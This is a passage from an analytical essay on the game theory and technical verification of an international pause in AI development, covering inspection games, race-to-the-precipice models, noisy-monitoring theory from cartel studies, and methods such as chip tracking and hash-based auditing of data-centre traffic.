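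For arms control, Avenhaus derives a condition under which a state always complies. If the state would gain d from an undetected violation and lose b from a detected one, it complies as long as its chance of escaping detection is below b/(b + d). In Gan's example, d is 0.7 and b is 1.5, so the threshold is 68%, as before.

The mathematics of deterrence in Gan's game is therefore old. Even the deadline has a precedent in the "critical time" games that Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) describe in *Inspection Games over Time*, where the inspector wins only by discovering a violation within a set period. Gan adds the participation condition and ties the deadline to the time one country needs to overtake the other. The penalty also differs from a fare dodger's fine, which benefits whoever collects it, because Gan's violator suffers only when its rival goes back to racing, which is bad for the rival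 too.

Unlike the ticket inspectors, Gan's countries fix the monitoring intensity before anyone decides whether to cheat. Maschler (1966) studied an inspector who can announce its strategy in advance in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*. Von Stengel (2014) shows in *Recursive Inspection Games* that if the inspector can commit to the announced probabilities, the inspectee complies even when it would do equally well by cheating. If the inspectee cheated instead, the inspector could make compliance strictly better by announcing slightly more frequent inspections.

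The commitment has to be real. Once everybody complies, the inspector is tempted to save the money, and a rival that expects inspections to lapse will start cheating again. This is an argument for continuous monitoring that has little to do with catching anyone. Sensors that both sides have already bought and installed are likely to keep running, while a finance ministry can cancel next year's visits. (It can also cancel the analysts who read the sensors.)

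Von Stengel's model also shows that deterrence ends when inspections run out. If an inspector has one visit to use in three periods, and the penalty for a caught violation equals the gain from a successful one, the best plan is to visit in the first period with probability 1/4, the second with 1/4 and the third with 1/2. The inspectee behaves until it sees the visit, then violates in every remaining period because it knows no more visits will come.

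### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Iklé pointed out in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of discovery does not deter a violator who expects no serious consequences. He considered four possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and military measures that go further. Forty years later, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) still called Iklé's question the fundamental one about compliance.

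Gan's game contains only the restoring kind of response. After a timely finding, the injured country chooses between resuming development, which earns it R, and continuing to wait, which earns it S. It will resume only if R > S, which in terms of the inputs means

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

Here Z is the value of control, and χ is the share of it that the country would win in a race. Y is the value of survival. c and d are the costs of developing and pausing (this d differs from the one in Avenhaus's formula), and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of catastrophe when one country advances and when both do. The left side is the control that the country recovers by resuming, weighted by the chance of survival. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to everything else the country values.

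In the example this is 1.2 against 0.8, so the threat is credible, but not by a wide margin. With the other inputs unchanged, it would stop being credible if the probability of catastrophe in a race rose from 40% to more than 53%, or if the countries valued survival at more than 3 instead of 1.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a race would be extremely dangerous. The physical side of Gan's model draws on a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. When Gan puts the scenario's risks into the game, the leader would rather be overtaken than restart the race. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, but the leader's threat to restart the race becomes credible only after 6.1 months.

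If a race carries a milder risk, such as a 28% chance of catastrophe, then from the first day countries can credibly threaten to abandon restraint. But avoiding the race is worth less to them, and the agreement barely works at the baseline cost of monitoring. Greater danger gives countries more reason to want restraint, but it also makes their threat to abandon it less credible.

Deterrence would be easier if the injured country had a response that hurt the violator more, and itself less, than a race would. If it could impose sanctions as well as resume development, leaving a caught violator with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, the chance of discovery needed for deterrence would fall from 32% to 22%. Export controls on chips might work if the injured country's side controls the supply and the violator has not already stockpiled what it needs.

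### Findings that are true, public and early enough

In Gan's game, every finding is true and both countries learn of it. In practice, monitors would sometimes raise false alarms, and violators would deny their violations. A government might have good evidence that it could not publish without exposing a source, or evidence that its own officials disagreed about.

All of this reduces the chance that discovery leads to a response. To deter a violator, the probability that a finding comes in time, multiplied by the probability that the rival believes it and acts on it, must reach 32%. At the highest monitoring intensity the countries would pay for, the chance of a timely finding is 49%, so the violator must expect a response to at least 65% of timely findings. If the countries bought only the minimum intensity, the violator would have to expect a response to every timely finding.

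Gan also assumes that a timely response fully restores the contested race, so that detection in the eleventh month works as well as detection in the first and the violator keeps nothing from its head start. That seems too optimistic. Months of secret research would leave the violator with better algorithms and trained models that no inspector could take back. If a caught violator ended up with more than about 1.76 instead of 1.0, keeping roughly a third of the advantage it sought, no monitoring intensity within the participation limit would deter it.

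### A violator that can stop and start

Once a country in Gan's game has started a breakout, it cannot stop, so it cannot pause when inspectors come close, hide the evidence and begin again. Its rival also cannot punish it later. Gan adopts these restrictions to keep the game small.

Actual violators would have more freedom. They could do forbidden research in short bursts, each too brief to produce a finding in time, and keep what they learned. In von Stengel's model, the inspectee can likewise violate repeatedly and keep the gains from every successful violation, and the inspector may never learn of those violations. The inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations the inspectee plans, so the inspector does not need to know that number. But this holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the violator stood to gain from it. A return to racing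 does not meet this condition, because the penalty is the same whether the violator was taking its first small step or its last large one.

An unbroken record helps more here than visits do, because a tamper-proof log of a data centre's workload would also include any bursts of activity between visits. But somebody would have to read the log before the gains from those bursts added up to a decisive lead.

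### Payoffs that the other side can only guess

The deterrence condition depends on how much the rival values a successful breakout, which nobody outside its government knows exactly. If a breakout were worth more than about 3.9 to a country instead of 3.2, with its other payoffs unchanged, deterring that country would take more monitoring than the countries would pay for. A negotiator could easily misjudge the value by that much, because it has no natural unit.

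Expectations about who would win a race also matter. Gan's baseline splits control equally. If the leader instead expects to win 60% of it, the follower has less to lose from a race and more to gain from a breakout. The follower's temptation rises from 0.38 to 0.57, and the shortest workable window rises from 6.89 to 11.15 months, close to the 12 available. At 65%, no agreement is possible even at the start because the follower would cheat, although the leader still prefers joint restraint to racing.

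It is also unclear what a breakout would win. Gan treats overtaking the leader's frozen frontier as decisive. But in the same model, if the follower breaks out at the start of a 36-month pause and the leader waits the whole time, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, because it does research so much faster once it restarts. That milestone is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The breakout payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it to coerce or disable its rival. If it isn't, the temptation to break out is smaller than Gan assumes, and the case for an agreement is stronger.

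### Why both countries may race anyway

If monitoring meets both conditions and every other premise holds, joint restraint is an equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by departing from it alone. But joint racing is still an equilibrium.

If its rival secretly races, a country that pauses will discover this in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw) and earn R. Otherwise it earns S. Its average payoff is always below R, the payoff from racing from the start. At the deterrence threshold, pausing against a racing rival is worth 0.73 and racing is worth 1.0, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. Monitoring therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which pausing is the best response only to a rival that also pauses.

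This makes the minimum intensity look risky. Gan finds that both countries prefer it to any other regime that supports cooperation, because it burdens them least. But at that intensity, a country gains nothing by complying rather than cheating if its rival complies, and loses by complying if its rival cheats. Any doubt that the rival will comply therefore makes cheating the better choice. Gan does not calculate how much doubt would be acceptable at higher intensities, but it follows from the same payoffs. With 0.045 findings a month, a country should comply if it thinks its rival is at least 52% likely to do so. With 0.056, that threshold falls to 36%, but the burden of monitoring then cancels the whole gain from cooperating.

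Signing the agreement might itself provide some reassurance. A country that meant to race regardless, and expected its rival to do the same, would have no reason to pay for monitoring. Signing therefore suggests that a country expects its rival to comply, in which case it does best to comply too. The inference is weaker if the country had other reasons to sign, such as pleasing allies or watching the rival's data centres.

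Gan's game covers a single round of decisions. If the countries expected to renew the agreement many times, cheating would put later rounds at risk, which could make restraint easier to sustain. Repetition would not remove the racing equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to race in every round has no future cooperation to protect.

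## When more information makes rivalry worse

Unlike the monitors in Gan's game, real monitors would produce false alarms, and they would probably also reveal how advanced each country's AI is. Either could make the rivalry more dangerous.

A developer can comply or cheat whether it is far ahead or far behind, so evidence of its compliance is different from evidence of its capability. A log showing that no training run exceeded the agreed cap is evidence of compliance, while a test score for the rival's best model is evidence of capability. The deterrence condition in Gan's game depends on evidence of compliance, but negotiators also need a rough idea of the gap between the countries to estimate the response window.

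### A race in which ignorance is safest

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − E, where E is the enmity between the teams, so at E = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

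Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score. When μ is large, teams usually differ in skill by more than that, so skill matters more than recklessness.

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Neither team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
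| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

To see where the extra danger comes from, take the second row and suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, it assumes it is probably well ahead, and its best safety level is half its capability. The stronger team chooses 0.95 and wins, with a 5% risk of disaster.

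If both capabilities are public, the leader has to worry about a runner-up that is only 0.1 behind. Call the leader's safety s and its lead g. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − g, so winning is worth at most s − g to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − E) to the runner-up. It stays out of the contest only if s − g is no more than s(1 − E), so the leader must keep its safety at or below g/E to deter it. In this example that limit is 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90%.

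The same knowledge reduces risk when the gap is wide. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.3, a leader that knows both can choose full safety, while a leader that knows only its own would choose a safety level of 0.75 and run a 25% risk. Averaged over all possible pairs, the knowledge adds more risk in close races than it removes in lopsided ones, except when both enmity and μ are low, as in the last row.

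The safest column is hard to take literally today. Armstrong and colleagues defended it in 2013 by arguing that researchers knew their resources but had no idea how hard AI would be. Developers now have a much better idea of what their own systems can do, so comparing the last two columns is more relevant. That comparison depends heavily on assuming that the highest score always wins. If a lead of 0.001 guarantees victory, a team that knows its rival is close has a very strong reason to cut corners.

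### When luck also matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption by letting the weaker performer win some of the time. They kept most of the rest of the set-up, with two states as the competitors. A state whose performance is ahead by L wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−DL)), where D is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52% chance of winning if D is 1, 65% if D is 6, and more than 99% if D is 50.

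In the main numerical example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when D is below 6 and riskier when D is above 6. Two states that know they are equally capable gain the most from a small cut in safety, but that gain shrinks quickly as luck matters more. Under private knowledge, much of the risk comes from weak states that gamble because they expect to be behind, and that incentive weakens more slowly.

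Even in a very decisive race, the difference in risk between public and private knowledge may be small. For the same values of μ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for the limit of a perfectly decisive race give a risk of about 49% in both cases. The claim that transparency about capabilities makes a race more dangerous is therefore much less general than the 2013 result suggests.

It is unclear how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as developers become more certain about how resources turn into progress. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed, and the United States then spent heavily on building the bomb. AI developers who can predict how much they will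 gain from more compute are probably closer to the situation in 1942. If automated research also turned a lead of weeks into a permanent one, decisiveness would be very high.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but an AI developer that is losing the race can also train a dangerous system. When the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, the safety level that states choose without any information falls to 55% of its value in the basic model, if enmity is 0.9 and that value was below the maximum. It falls because a state's caution reduces only its own chance of winning, while both states benefit from the lower risk of disaster.

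### Exaggerated missiles and ambiguous AI

Secrecy about capability can also drive a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the intercontinental missile race of the late 1950s, when Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with 40 American ones. Accurate information would have removed one reason for the American build-up. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned the truth.

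The launch of Sputnik in 1957 fits the opposite prediction. It showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The Eisenhower administration, which had not treated its own satellite programme as urgent, launched a satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the model, but they are too few and too different from one another to test it.

Contributors to the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) have a similar disagreement about whether uncertainty or speed is the greater danger in AI. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period in which governments can only guess at each other's capabilities would invite miscalculation, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks competitive pressure is itself the danger because it already leads companies to cut corners. Both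 could be right, since openness might prevent an attack based on an exaggerated fear and still encourage two well-matched developers to skimp on safety.

It seems safer for a monitoring regime to report compliance in detail and capability only as far as the limit requires. Inspectors could confirm that every training run stayed below the cap without publishing how well the resulting models performed. This works less well if the agreement limits capability itself, because inspectors would then have to test the models. Even if they reported only a pass or a fail, years of chip counts and passes would still give each side a good idea of how close the other was. If restraint then collapsed, both sides would start racing with that knowledge, which is the most dangerous kind in a decisive race.

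### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Noisy evidence of compliance causes a different problem. Much of the theory comes from the study of cartels, groups of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high. The members face a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Gan's game.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak. They agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then restrict output again.

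In equilibrium no firm cheats by overproducing, and every firm can work this out. When the price falls below the trigger, they all know that weak demand is the cause, but they still punish one another. If they did not, low prices would no longer lead to punishment, and overproducing would become profitable.

False alarms can do considerable harm. Suppose an AI agreement has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, and each alarm leads to six months of racing. The parties would show restraint for 20 months on average, race for six, and start again. They would spend 23% of their time racing even if neither ever broke the rules. A single six-month race could also do permanent damage, which a price war rarely does.

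Two assumptions produce this result. The signal is imperfect, and the firms cannot tell who is responsible for a low price, so they cannot punish one firm alone. AI monitors could often reduce both problems. An alarm at a data centre concerns a known owner, and inspectors can investigate it before anyone resumes racing, whereas the firms in the model have nothing to inspect.

### What a single alarm is worth

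Even very accurate sensors produce many false alarms if there are enough of them. Suppose a regime checks 1,000 sites every day, and each check of a compliant site has a 0.01% chance of wrongly indicating a violation. That makes 365,000 checks a year and about 36 false alarms, or one every ten days.

How seriously to take an alarm depends on how common violations are. Suppose that on any given day a site has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in violation, and that the check catches 90% of violations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

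P(violation | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 8%.

So even if a sensor is right about compliant sites 99.99% of the time, 11 out of 12 of its alarms are false. A government that resumed racing after every alarm would usually be reacting to an error.

A second check changes this a great deal, even if it is much less accurate than the first. Suppose inspectors follow up each alarm with a test that also catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites. A second positive result would raise the probability of a violation from 8% to 89%, while a clean result would lower it to about 1%. False alarms would survive the second test about once every three years, compared with one every ten days from the first test alone. The regime would confirm 81% of violations instead of 90%, but that is still far above the 32% chance of timely discovery that deters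 a breakout in Gan's example.

The calculation requires the two tests to make independent errors. If a faulty software update causes one sensor to misclassify a maintenance job as a training run, a second sensor with the same software will probably make the same error and add almost no information. Pairing a power meter with an inspector's visit is therefore better than using two meters from one supplier. Following up also uses part of the response window.

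The result also depends heavily on how common violations are assumed to be. A government that thinks they are 100 times as common, at 1 in 1,000, should be 90% confident that the first alarm is a real violation. Two governments could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same reading was almost certainly an error or almost certainly a breakout. Suspicion would be highest in a crisis, when a mistaken response would also do the most harm. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on which follow-up tests to run and what counts as a confirmed violation.

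### Better evidence and faster reactions

In one important sense, more accurate evidence makes restraint easier to sustain. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that the set of outcomes rivals can sustain expands when they get a better signal, meaning one that would reproduce the old signal if random noise were added to it. Roughly speaking, players with the better signal can do everything they could do before and possibly more.

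That result concerns the quality of evidence, with the timing of the game held fixed. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that speed has a separate effect. It compared a lower interest rate, which makes players care more about the future, with two ways of speeding up the game: letting players change their actions more often and giving them accumulated information sooner. If players can observe each other perfectly, all three changes have the same effect. If the evidence is noisy, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but speeding up the game can damage it.

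The reason is partly statistical. Suppose a meter gives one noisy reading a day, and cheating raises the average reading by a fifth of the normal day-to-day standard deviation. The parties will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm over 100 days. If they judged each day's reading alone, they would need a threshold so high that they had only about a 10% chance of ever catching a party that cheated on all 100 days. If they instead judged the average of the same 100 readings once, at the end, the chance would be 64%.

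Analysts could get much of this benefit by keeping a running total, but if the parties can see it, one with an unusually clean record after 60 days knows that it has room to cheat before the total reaches the threshold. The inspectorate may do better to collect readings continuously and keep the total to itself until the review date. If the response window is only a few weeks, though, the parties could not wait for 100 days of readings and would need a more accurate meter.

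Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, showed that two firms cannot sustain any collusion if noisy information arrives continuously without sudden events, the firms can respond very quickly, and the signal depends only on their total output. The result holds even if the firms can pay each other compensation, and even if a glance at the price chart would reveal whether they were colluding. Over a short enough interval, almost every movement in the price is noise, and the price wars needed to deter cheating become so frequent that they eliminate all the gains from collusion.

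A real cartel of producers of lysine, an amino acid, escaped from this position. The producers first tried to monitor a target price, but this failed. When the price fell, they blamed one another, and they had no proof that the American firm ADM was in fact overproducing. They then had their trade association collect each company's output figures every month. A company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. Under this system, the cartel reacted more slowly, had a separate signal for each member, and set penalties in proportion to how much a member had oversold.

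An AI agreement can avoid the impossible case in the same ways. Data from a declared site concern only one party, unlike the shared lysine price. National electricity demand is a poorer signal because many other things affect it. Some of the best evidence also comes as a sudden event, such as a broken seal or an undeclared shipment of chips. In the model of Pearce and colleagues, players who act very often can still sustain limited cooperation if bad news arrives as distinct events. They cannot if the only events are good news, because a short period without good news is almost no evidence of cheating.

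### Details that help a cheater

Accurate information can do harm if it shows a party how best to cheat. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) sought to explain why several cartels had kept their members' sales and prices private, even though transparency is usually thought to hold a cartel together. They showed that privacy can sometimes increase a cartel's profits, because a firm that knows more about its rivals can break the agreement at a more profitable time or in a more profitable way. According to MIT News (2018), their model links transparency with collusion mainly in volatile markets, where firms may need more information to forecast sales and demand.

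*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a bidding cartel that the authorities had detected. The members chose in advance who would win each contract, and when they worried about defection, they kept the winner's planned bid secret from the designated losers. A loser that knew the winner would bid $100 million could bid $99 million and take the contract. Without that knowledge, it would have to guess. It might bid too low and give up much of the profit, or bid too high and reveal its disloyalty without winning the contract.

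This is consistent with Kandori, who considered better evidence of what players had already done. The cartels withheld information that would have helped a member plan its next move. An AI monitoring regime would produce plenty of both kinds of information. Each party needs to know whether the other complied last month, but not which sensors are awaiting repair, how close a reading came to the alarm threshold, or when its rival will be slow to respond because its largest data centre is offline. An inspectorate could withhold these details and still report every confirmed violation promptly.

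Together, the models imply that accurate evidence about each party is more useful than faster access to a vague signal. They also imply that it is better to collect evidence quickly but decide more slowly whether to punish, as far as the response window allows. If that window shrinks to a few days, better sensors and quick independent checks become essential, because there is no time to average out the noise.

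### Evidence from experiments and a concrete market

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested the claim about speed in a laboratory experiment with 96 participants in Tilburg. Players were paired, and each chose to produce three or four units. If both chose three, each earned 2 points on average, and if both chose four, each earned nothing. If one player cheated by choosing four while the other chose three, the cheater earned 4 and the other lost 1. The players saw only the price. One player's cheating lowered it by 1 on average, but random shocks with a standard deviation of 1.3 often hid the change.

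The players had to keep each choice for one, two or three periods, depending on their group. In theory, they could sustain collusion only with the two-period wait, because one period gave them too little evidence and three made cheating too profitable. Overall, the groups cooperated at rates of 25%, 25% and 21%, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. But each player played the game seven times with different partners, and the pattern changed with experience. At first, the one-period group, which could react fastest, cooperated most. Its rate of cooperation in the opening period then fell by about five percentage points with each new game, while the two-period group's rate held steady. In the last two games, the two-period group cooperated most, though not significantly more than the one-period group.

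That is fairly weak support for the theory. The finding that speed failed to help is more interesting, because Bigoni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with perfect monitoring in which the median rate of cooperation reached 90% when players could react almost continuously. They suggest that international agreements may also work best with an intermediate speed of reaction. Unlike the participants, however, governments can investigate an alarm.

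*Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) reports an experiment that varied the noise in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where both players saw the same imperfect signal of past behaviour. As theory predicts, payoffs fell as the noise increased. Players earned less than the theoretical maximum when there was little noise, but more than it when there was a lot. Their behaviour best fitted a simple strategy of comparing the latest signal with a fixed threshold and cooperating or punishing accordingly.

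People also seem to adjust to unreliable evidence by becoming more forgiving. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect information with noisy signals that were either seen by both players or private to each. Participants sustained cooperation in all three versions, but they used more lenient strategies when signals were noisy, which reduced the damage from errors. Leniency would be riskier in an AI agreement, where the first violation a government overlooks might be decisive.

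A case from the Danish concrete market shows how strongly accurate information can support restraint. In 1993, the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to stimulate competition. Instead, average prices of those grades rose by 15–20% within a year. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports this rise and finds little support for explaining it by an economic upturn or a shortage of capacity.

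They argued that publication had made secret discounts visible. A firm that undercut its rivals could now expect them to notice and respond, so it had less reason to try. This evidence comes from one market, and the explanation rests partly on ruling out alternatives. But the published figures were accurate and identified each firm, which under the theory should help rivals coordinate, and they appear to have reduced competition without a formal agreement or anyone to enforce it.

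## What can be watched in AI development

Rivals can sustain restraint more easily when they have accurate evidence about each party separately, and AI development leaves a good deal of it. Factories ship chips, data centres draw power, cables carry data, and employees know what they worked on. But each source would miss some violations, so monitors need to combine them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job in two. Monitors have to show that the declared uses of compute comply with the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses. A use counts as large if it takes thousands of high-end AI chips several months. Each half splits again, which leaves four questions:

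1. Did the operator of a data centre really do the work it declared?
2. Did that work comply with the rules?
3. Did the chips at declared sites also do work that the operator left out?
4. Does anyone have a large stock of chips that nobody has declared?

A cheater would exploit the question that monitors answer worst. If monitors would catch 95% of violations on the first three questions and 20% on the last, the regime as a whole would catch about 20%, less than the 32% needed for deterrence in Gan's example.

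### Chip production and sales

Anyone who wants an undeclared data centre has to get chips for it, and very few factories make them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of factories making the leading AI chips at fewer than 20.

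Monitors' basic method is to compare the production and sales records that manufacturers hand over with the number of chips that owners declare. If the records show 5 million chips and owners declare 4.9 million, only 2% are missing, but those 100,000 chips would be enough for a very large covert project. To rule out a project with 5,000 chips, the comparison would have to be accurate to 0.1%.

Inspectors could make the accounts more accurate by checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using cameras and serial numbers that are hard to fake. They might not discover a missing shipment until the next check, weeks or months later. But a cheater has to divert chips before training on them, so monitors may still learn of the preparations before the breakout begins. Tracking the machines that make chips would give even longer notice. Scher and Thiergart think it could probably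 prevent covert chip production for years.

Chips sold before the tracking began are a bigger problem. Millions were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of nobody who had tracked them centrally. Consumer graphics cards are another gap. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Developers can also rent chips in countries outside the agreement, so monitors would need those countries' cooperation too.

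Timing a chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known place could help to verify the chip's location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could sign in its place. Some AI chips already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would withstand an attack by a determined state. In November 2024 they thought a secure version was at least two years away.

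Even a perfect register of chips and their locations would not show what any of them was computing.

### Data centres

Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for the satellites and other intelligence equipment with which a state watches its rivals from outside. Governments already have this equipment and need nobody's permission to use it. Satellite images, including infrared ones, can help them find large data centres. These take months to build, so even an image every few days would give early notice of a new one.

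Harack and colleagues think such methods can show the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as how much it is investing in chips and power, but cannot reliably reveal the details of its computations. Small sites are also easy to miss. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and probably only a small fraction of them house AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think a search might work if the sites that matter hold more than 50,000 chips each. They would rather track chips than look for secret buildings, partly because developers can increasingly train one model across several smaller data centres.

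Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement because the images cannot settle any of the four questions alone. The images are still worth having, since hiding a data centre from satellites adds to its cost and involves more people, any of whom might reveal it.

While a declared site is being built, inspectors can compare the building with its plans to check for undisclosed rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Once the chips are installed, inspectors can count them, compare a random sample with the register, and set up cameras to record any that are removed, although someone has to look at the footage. Inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing just by counting them.

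### The work done on declared compute

Monitors can start with compute accounting, which compares the chip-hours available at a site with the chip-hours its operator can account for. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the operator can account for 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 are equivalent to about 420 chips running all month, which is too few for a large training run.

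The operator could overstate how much compute its declared work needed, so monitors need their own measurements. Sensors can record power draw and temperature. If the declared work took suspiciously long or used too much power, the chips may also have been doing something else. The readings are immediate but imprecise. A 5% error would amount to 500 chips at this site and 10,000 at a site with 200,000.

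Power readings may also help distinguish training from running a finished model, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work well against a state trying to disguise the difference. They are more hopeful about physically limiting the connections between chips. Technicians would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text that customers send and receive, but not the far larger volume of data that many chips exchange when they train one model together. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.

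Cloud companies, which rent out chips, could provide an earlier signal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud companies confirm this before giving them access to chips. The board considers this technically feasible. The system would reveal little about a developer that owned its chips, or about a state that controlled the cloud company.

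The most detailed record would come from the AI chips themselves. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which can log the chip's work and sign the log. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, through which all of the chip's data would pass. Together, these processors could certify that a model's training stayed below an agreed amount of compute without revealing the exact figure. They could also enforce a rule, for example by blocking any chip whose licence had expired.

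These signed records would be available almost immediately and could be very precise, but rivals would have to trust the chips. Baker and colleagues describe a mixed security record, including several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated leading companies' protections. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

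### Recording traffic and checking a sample

Separate devices avoid the worst of this problem because engineers can keep them simple and add them to existing data centres. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working paper for MIRI) describes a complete system of this kind. It draws on a gateway for data-centre traffic that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents for the same purpose.

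The system relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can compute the same hash, but the hash does not reveal the data, and in practice nobody can find different data that produce it. Once an auditor has the hash, the operator can no longer change its story about the data. The check then proceeds as follows:

1. Technicians isolate a group of servers so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables. Guards, cameras and sensors protect the perimeter.
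2. A tap on each cable copies the traffic and computes a hash for every batch. The tap is a very simple device that nobody can reprogram.
3. The hashes go to the auditor over a glass fibre that splits in two, so that the operator sees exactly what the auditor receives. The operator recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The operator keeps the original data and lists what each batch was, such as an answer to a customer or a file transfer.
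5. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the operator has to deliver the matching data to a sealed facility inside its own data centre.
6. The facility contains one computer that the operator trusts, one that the auditor trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each compares the data with the hashes, then re-runs the work with the model and settings that the operator declared.
7. The computers also check whether the work complied with the rules, for example by looking for an unapproved model. If all three agree, the facility sends a minimal result to both sides.

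The only parts of this system that both sides must trust are simple ones such as the fibre splitters, not chips. Inspectors from either side can examine a splitter under a microscope.

An operator that cannot produce the data, or produces data that do not match the hash, has failed the check. Other results are less clear. If the re-run gives a different answer, it could mean a false declaration or a technical fault. If the three computers disagree, the facility releases nothing and someone has to investigate. Cankaya does not specify a procedure for such investigations, although the parties would need one in place to deal with false alarms.

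The re-run also has to give exactly the same answer as the original. This is difficult because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can change with the order of addition. On AI chips, that order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chips process together. The operator would therefore record these details so that the facility could reproduce the rounding.

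An auditor needs to re-run only a small random sample of the work, whereas re-running everything would take about as much compute as the original. If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks n records at random, the probability of drawing at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 1% false records and 300 samples, that is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Records checked | Chance of drawing a false one if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
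| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

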